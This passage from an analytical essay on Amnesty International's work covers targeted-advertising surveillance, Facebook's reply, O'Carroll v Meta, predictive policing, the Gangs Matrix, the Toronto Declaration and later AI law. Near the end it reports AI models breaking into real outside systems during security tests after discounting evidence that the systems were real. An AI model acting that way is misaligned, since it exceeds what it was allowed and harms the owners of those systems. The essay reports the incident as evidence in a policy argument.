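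If Amnesty is right, the companies cannot solve the problem by behaving better. Amnesty pointed to the $5 billion penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019, after which the company's share price rose. The settlement added privacy controls but left targeted advertising in place. Amnesty also treated the companies' many privacy scandals as a normal part of how their business works. It called the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data from 87 million Facebook profiles, "the tip of the iceberg".

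Amnesty wanted governments to guarantee a right "not to be tracked" and, as a first step, to stop companies from denying access to people who did not consent to the use of their data for advertising. It also asked for rules that would let people move to another service and still communicate with those who stayed. It left the companies to find another way to make money. In Amnesty's press release *Facebook and Google's pervasive surveillance poses an unprecedented danger to human rights*, Secretary General Kumi Naidoo said that the technology behind the internet was compatible with human rights but the business model was not.

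### The companies' replies

Facebook answered in a six-page letter from Steve Satterfield, its director of privacy and public policy, which Amnesty printed in full. Satterfield objected mainly to the word "surveillance", writing that nobody has to join Facebook, whereas government surveillance is involuntary. This difference is real, but it doesn't answer Amnesty's argument that Facebook's dominance makes the choice less than free, and it doesn't apply to people who never joined. Satterfield acknowledged that Facebook may receive information about those people from other websites, but said it does not build profiles of them.

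Several of his other answers are narrower than they first appear. He wrote that Facebook required only a name, age, gender and contact details at sign-up. But Facebook collects much more once people use the service. He also said Facebook would receive less data because it planned to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging apps. It would still have the metadata, which Amnesty considered more valuable than content for predicting behaviour on a large scale.

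Satterfield's best point was that advertising lets billions of people speak and organise without paying, including many who could not afford a subscription. He complained that the summary Amnesty had sent him left this out. The published report does acknowledge the "real value" of the services, but Amnesty did not show that a company could provide them free on the same scale without targeted advertising. Google's early practice is evidence that a search engine can carry advertisements without personal profiles, but it does not show that the search engine would earn as much that way.

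He added that Amnesty itself used Facebook advertisements to reach supporters and raise money. Bhutta, Amnesty's global director of marketing and communications, replied in *We called out Facebook and Google but still need them* that this dependence was exactly the problem. The reply is consistent with Amnesty's argument about dominance, and an organisation can criticise a system it finds hard to avoid. But buying advertisements goes further than having an account. Amnesty was paying for the targeting it wanted governments to curb, presumably because the targeting worked.

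Google sent no comparable letter, but its senior staff spoke to Amnesty and then supplied information about its policies, including the controls that let users limit personalised advertisements. Amnesty asked both companies whether their human rights due diligence covered the effects of the business model as a whole. Google said that it carried out due diligence across its business, which could mean that it reviewed each product but not how the company earns its money. Facebook did not answer.

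### O'Carroll's case against Meta

O'Carroll later tested part of the argument in court, in her own name. She had noticed advertisements about pregnancy on Facebook before she had told people privately that she was pregnant, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025). In 2022 she sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. British data protection law gives people an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and she argued that targeted advertising counts as direct marketing. Meta replied that it aimed advertisements at groups of at least 100 people rather than at individuals.

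The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, intervened to assist the court. The ICO concluded from the written evidence that Meta was using O'Carroll's data for direct marketing and that she had an absolute right to stop it. Meta's argument about groups is weak on this point, since the company has to process a person's data to decide which groups they belong to.

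O'Carroll and Meta settled on 21 March 2025, shortly before the trial, and Meta agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. The settlement gave her roughly what Amnesty had wanted for everyone. One of her solicitors, Alexander Lawrence-Archer, confirmed to Computer Weekly that the court had not decided the legal issues, so the case set no binding precedent. Other users can still cite the regulator's view, repeated in the ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), that organisations must give people a clear way to opt out.

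Milmo (2025) reported in *UK* that Meta also said it was considering offering British users a paid version without advertisements. A subscription would let people refuse targeting and keep their account. Those who could not afford it would still have to give up their data, so it would only partly meet Amnesty's objection about consent.

Amnesty's demands have since become more sweeping. *Our Rights in the Digital World*, an undated campaign page, calls for a ban on surveillance advertising, whereas the 2019 report asked first for an end to forced consent. In August 2025, Amnesty's briefing *Breaking up with Big Tech* urged governments to use competition law to curb the market power of Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. In 2019, Amnesty had warned that breaking up the largest companies would not be enough, because the smaller companies that replaced them could keep tracking people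 for advertising.

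## What did he argue about artificial intelligence, discrimination and automation?

In 2018 Elsayed-Ali argued that any ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) should be based on existing human rights law. His main concern was machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer has written. If the data reflect past discrimination, the software can repeat it. He made this case in one essay and touched on related questions in one interview. His colleagues produced most of what Amnesty published on AI in those years.

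### The initiative and the statement to Congress

Amnesty was already campaigning against autonomous weapons when its Secretary General, Salil Shetty, announced an AI and human rights initiative at a UN summit in Geneva on 7 June 2017. In the speech, *Artificial Intelligence for good*, Shetty (2017) described two versions of 2037. In one, automation has destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs, insecure work has largely replaced them, and AI systems decide who gets healthcare or a mortgage. In the other, software corrects bias in data, and governments have banned weapons that kill without human control. Amnesty planned to write human rights principles for AI and to research how governments were already using it, starting with the police. It also wanted to find out whether AI could help with human rights work.

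Amnesty International's technology and human rights team set out its concerns in more detail in *May 22 Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a statement to the Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress. Team members Anna Bacciarelli and Joe Westby signed it with Joanne Lin of Amnesty's American section, but Elsayed-Ali did not.

Amnesty expected automation to cause massive job losses, especially in low-skilled work, and feared that women would suffer most. It asked the US government to invest in retraining, protect workers in the gig economy and consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It made no estimate of its own, and Shetty had given no source for his "hundreds of millions". Elsayed-Ali did not discuss job losses in either his essay or his interview that summer, so these views cannot safely be credited to him.

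On privacy, Amnesty warned that AI makes it much easier to combine scattered data into a detailed profile of one person. A company can then use information from one part of someone's life to make decisions about a different part. The insurer Admiral, for example, had tried to use customers' Facebook data in its decisions.

Amnesty was also concerned that people harmed by an automated decision often have no remedy. Deep learning, a type of machine learning modelled loosely on the brain, can produce results that even a system's developers cannot explain. Someone who doesn't know why a system refused them a benefit cannot easily challenge the refusal. Amnesty therefore opposed using AI where it could cause harm and nobody could effectively be held responsible.

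Amnesty wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without meaningful human control. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and Amnesty argued that a machine could not make those judgements. Better technology might weaken that argument, but it would not answer Amnesty's other objection, that no court can punish a machine and that commanders cannot foresee everything it will do. States have still not agreed a ban. Amnesty International's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) reports that rights groups were calling for a global treaty again in November 2026.

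### How biased data feeds on itself

To show how AI can discriminate, Amnesty told Congress about a simulation of predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the simulation, and Lum summarised it in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), an article for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which does statistical work for human rights organisations.

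Lum and Isaac ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They used a public health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Police would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

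The bias can grow with each patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but officers have patrolled the first more heavily and recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the second. The software sends an extra patrol to the first district, where it finds ten more offences. The record is now 70 to 40, so the software sends the next patrol to the first district as well. The second district's count stays at 40 because nobody is looking for crime there.

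In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered two objections: PredPol did not use its software to predict drug crime, and people don't always take drugs at home. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and she argued that any crime record is distorted by where police patrol and who reports offences. The feedback loop doesn't depend on knowing exactly where people take drugs, but it does depend on patrols adding to the records. It should therefore be strongest for offences that police discover themselves, and it is probably weaker for burglary, which victims often report.

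PredPol defended its algorithm by saying that it used no data on race. This defence is weak in a city where neighbourhoods differ by race, because location carries much of the same information. However, The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not examine predictions police had actually used. The study is good evidence of how a feedback loop can arise, but not of how often one has arisen.

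### The Gangs Matrix

Amnesty's other policing example came from its own research in London. The Metropolitan Police had created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to list suspected gang members and score the risk they posed. Amnesty reported in May 2018 that 78% of those listed were Black, which was out of proportion to the share of Black people both in London's population and among those responsible for serious youth violence there.

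The Matrix is better evidence about bad data than about advanced AI. In *Escaping the Matrix*, Ffrench and Whitfield (2024) call it "nothing more than a spreadsheet of names". Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST, a group that took the police to court over the Matrix. She and Whitfield write that people could be listed just for their friendships, or for being the victim of a crime that police thought was linked to gangs. The police shared the names with other public bodies. One young man lost his college place. More than a year after their son died, a family received a letter threatening to evict them unless he left his gang.

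The Metropolitan Police defended the Matrix with figures on 7,000 people who had been on it. Their convictions and cautions rose before police added them, fell sharply while they were listed, and kept falling after they came off. This doesn't show that the Matrix worked, because police add people when their offending is unusually high, and it would often fall afterwards anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar people whom police had left off the list.

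The data protection regulator, the ICO, served an enforcement notice on the force in November 2018. UNJUST and the musician Awate Suleiman began their legal challenge in January 2021, and the police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. They conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life but did not admit racial discrimination. Thousands of people came off the list. In *Gangs*, the Home Office minister Jones (2025) confirmed to Parliament that the police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and deleted its data a year later.

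The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the Gangs Matrix, scores people on specific offences for a limited time, and the police don't share it with partner agencies. On the day the Matrix closed, the campaign group behind the legal case warned in Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) that the new tool would repeat the discrimination.

The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) list 1,632 people in July 2026. Officers recorded 62% of them as Black, but only 45% described themselves that way. Both figures are far above the Black share of London's population. Part of the gap between them probably arises because 15% stated no ethnicity and another 7% described themselves as mixed White and Black. To judge whether the tool discriminates, one would also need to know the ethnicity of everyone who meets its criteria, including people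 the police have missed.

### Human rights law or AI ethics?

In his August 2018 essay *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, which openDemocracy republished, Elsayed-Ali was encouraged that academics and many businesses were taking the ethics of AI seriously. But he found human rights standards "largely missing from the debate", usually mentioned only in passing.

He was particularly worried by the idea that AI ethics should depend on culture. If every society wrote its own rules, people would be better protected in some places than in others. He thought this made little sense for a technology that crosses borders. A company could, for example, withdraw a discriminatory product in one country and keep selling it in another.

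Human rights law also has a settled definition of discrimination, which is useful for machine learning. Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) explains that it covers unequal treatment that has the "purpose or effect" of denying people their rights. A victim therefore doesn't have to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate.

The case for human rights law is weaker on enforcement. *Human rights and AI*, a later page by the Toronto Declaration's drafters, dismisses ethical principles as "not universal, measurable or enforceable" and describes human rights as "ethics codified with law". But governments ratify different treaties and enforce them unevenly, so protection under human rights law also varies by place. Companies' responsibilities came mainly from the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding, so Elsayed-Ali could use human rights law as a common standard for criticising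 a company but often could not use it to make the company stop.

### The Toronto Declaration

Amnesty and the digital rights group Access Now led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration, which applies human rights law to machine learning. More than 30 experts worked on the text in Toronto on 15 May 2018, according to Access Now, and the organisers launched it the next day. The declaration was a collective work, but Elsayed-Ali explained and defended it in his openDemocracy essay, writing that "we" had chosen its focus on equality.

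The declaration's three main parts cover the duties of states, the responsibilities of companies and the right to a remedy. A parole risk score is a useful test of all three. Software compares a prisoner with people released in the past and estimates how likely the prisoner is to commit another crime. A parole board uses the score to help decide whether to release the prisoner. Amnesty had told Congress about an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica found one such score to be highly discriminatory.

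Under the declaration, a state must identify the risks of a system, disclose where it uses machine learning, and arrange independent oversight. It should be especially careful in the justice system. Before a parole board used the score, the government would have to check whether it wrongly marked some groups as dangerous. It would also have to tell the public about the score and make clear who was legally responsible for the decisions.

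The company that sells the score would have to carry out human rights due diligence. If it found that its data recorded arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, it would have to correct for this. Where the risk to rights was significant, it should submit the system to an independent audit. It should also publish technical details, its data sources and samples of the training data. This could be the hardest demand to meet, because companies often treat such information as a trade secret.

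If the board refused parole, the prisoner would have a right to an effective remedy. In practice, the prisoner would need to know that the board had used a score, understand how it affected the decision and be able to challenge it before someone with the power to order a new hearing.

The declaration is not legally binding, so nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring it. The Verge noted its non-binding status when reporting on the launch, and said it was unclear how its principles would translate into software development. The drafters can reasonably reply that many of the duties it sets out for states already existed in binding treaties, though the companies' responsibilities did not.

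The lack of practical detail is a bigger problem for engineers. Suppose a score assesses 100 prisoners from each of two groups, and that 50 in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high risk and would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Marked high risk but would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, the score marks as high risk 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it marks would reoffend. But it wrongly marks 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). When reoffending rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no score can make all three measures equal. An engineer has to choose which measures to equalize, and a general duty not to discriminate doesn't determine that choice.

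Elsayed-Ali called the declaration "just a first step" and wrote that engineers and product managers needed practical guidelines to apply it. He said Amnesty was starting to work on this with engineers and researchers.

The declaration is also narrow, covering only equality and non-discrimination. The drafters reasoned that equality underpins other rights, that evidence of harm already existed, and that a text with many contributors needed clear limits. These are good reasons to keep a first document narrow, but a parole score that was equally unreliable for everyone might pass a test for discrimination and still keep people in prison without justification.

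### Which decisions should stay human?

A month before the essay appeared, Elsayed-Ali discussed AI more freely with Neill and Gibbons. He had "a very strong view that robots don't have rights", because nobody had identified consciousness in robots or AI, and consciousness is different from intelligence. He also said that people know very little about how consciousness arises. That supports caution more than firm denial, because failing to find consciousness is weak evidence of its absence when nobody knows what to look for. He accepted that artificial consciousness might one day be possible but expected it to be very different from human consciousness.

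Elsayed-Ali was most concerned about decisions that affect people's lives, such as who gets a loan or parole. He said that people can choose to forgive or help someone, so they can base decisions on more than mathematical rules, and that when they do this well, "nothing beats humans". He also said that parole boards can be prejudiced, and thought that machines might help people overcome some of their biases. He did not say exactly which decisions people should keep making, or whether a person who merely approves a computer's recommendation is really making the decision.

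His "biggest worry" was that people would lose control of systems they trusted because the systems seemed sophisticated. He gave the example of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and can spread far beyond what its creator intended. He imagined similar failures in systems that decided who went to prison or even controlled nuclear weapons, though he made clear that such systems were not controlling nuclear weapons.

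He also thought it very possible that people would connect their brains to powerful computers within 50 or 100 years. Together with gene editing, this could eventually divide humanity into people with enhanced abilities and people without them. He wanted societies to start thinking about what equality would mean then.

### Neither dystopia nor utopia

In the essay, Elsayed-Ali wrote that presenting AI as either a dystopia or a utopia distracts from real risks and from useful applications. Amnesty had been more dismissive the year before, when Bacciarelli wrote "Forget Terminator" in *Artificial intelligence*, her article for the organization after the Geneva summit. She placed machines with human-level intelligence in "the realm of science fiction" and focused on narrow AI, which performs a specific task. Her examples were software that recommends parole decisions and a system that cut disabled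 people's healthcare in Idaho.

Amnesty's criticism became sharper after Elsayed-Ali left. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Damini Satija, then head of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, warned in an Amnesty statement against letting "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" lead the summit at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. She cited a Dutch system that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, some of whom were still waiting for justice. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published in 2024 by Access Now, Amnesty's partner in the Toronto Declaration, went further and complained of fear-mongering over "science fiction risks that will never materialize".

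By late 2026, general-purpose AI models work as agents on long tasks and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

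Bacciarelli's description of AI as software for one specific task is therefore out of date. The break-ins were far from an existential threat, but they make it hard to dismiss loss of control as speculation, as Satija's statement risked doing, or to say, as Access Now did, that it will never happen. Satija was still right that governments should not neglect people harmed by welfare systems. Elsayed-Ali's position has held up better because he rejected exaggerated claims about AI while taking loss of control seriously.

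### From principles to binding law

Amnesty and its partners have since pressed for enforceable laws. In April 2024, the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, was completing the first binding human rights treaty on AI. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) called for bans on predictive policing, facial recognition in public places and several other uses. Amnesty objected that the draft let each state decide whether to ban such uses and how far to regulate private companies. It also opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

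The treaty and the European Union's AI Act were both adopted that year, but Access Now complained that exceptions had badly weakened them. The AI Act now has the enforcement powers that the Toronto Declaration lacked. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Global rules are much less developed. In November 2026 the UN human rights chief said AI was being governed in an almost mediaeval way, with a few technology barons holding power, according to Digital Journal's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026).

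Amnesty has also published practical guidance, mainly for activists, journalists and affected people rather than the engineers Elsayed-Ali had in mind. Amnesty International UK's *New Amnesty toolkit arms activists to hold states and tech giants accountable* announces a guide to investigating automated systems in welfare, policing, healthcare and education. The guide includes research templates and advice on campaigns and lawsuits. One case study covers Denmark, where the welfare authority used AI to select people for fraud investigations. Amnesty found that this risked discriminating against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes.

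In May 2026, Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell*, which its website lists as *Unlawful by design*, examined the generative AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, which produce text, images and other content. Amnesty argues that companies violate privacy when they copy huge amounts of personal data from the internet without consent to train these models. As it argued about Google and Facebook in 2019, it holds that indiscriminate collection on this scale can never be proportionate. It wants states to prohibit standalone products built this way and those that show patterns of discrimination.

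This would be a very broad ban, since Amnesty itself says that most large commercial systems cannot work without data from the web. The briefing relies largely on existing research and company documents, and some of its technical explanations are poor. Its glossary correctly defines a model's parameters as values adjusted during training, but elsewhere the briefing calls them a "number of predictive models". Such mistakes do not invalidate the privacy argument, which depends on how companies collect data.

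Meta replied that it did not have time to answer each part of the analysis and sent links to its policies and reports. Likhita Banerji, who now heads the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, said in Amnesty International's *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026) that the companies' choices were "not inevitable". As one alternative, Amnesty suggests smaller language models trained on less data for a particular field. These could replace a chatbot for some specialised tasks, but Amnesty does not show that they could handle as wide a range of tasks as the systems it wants to ban.
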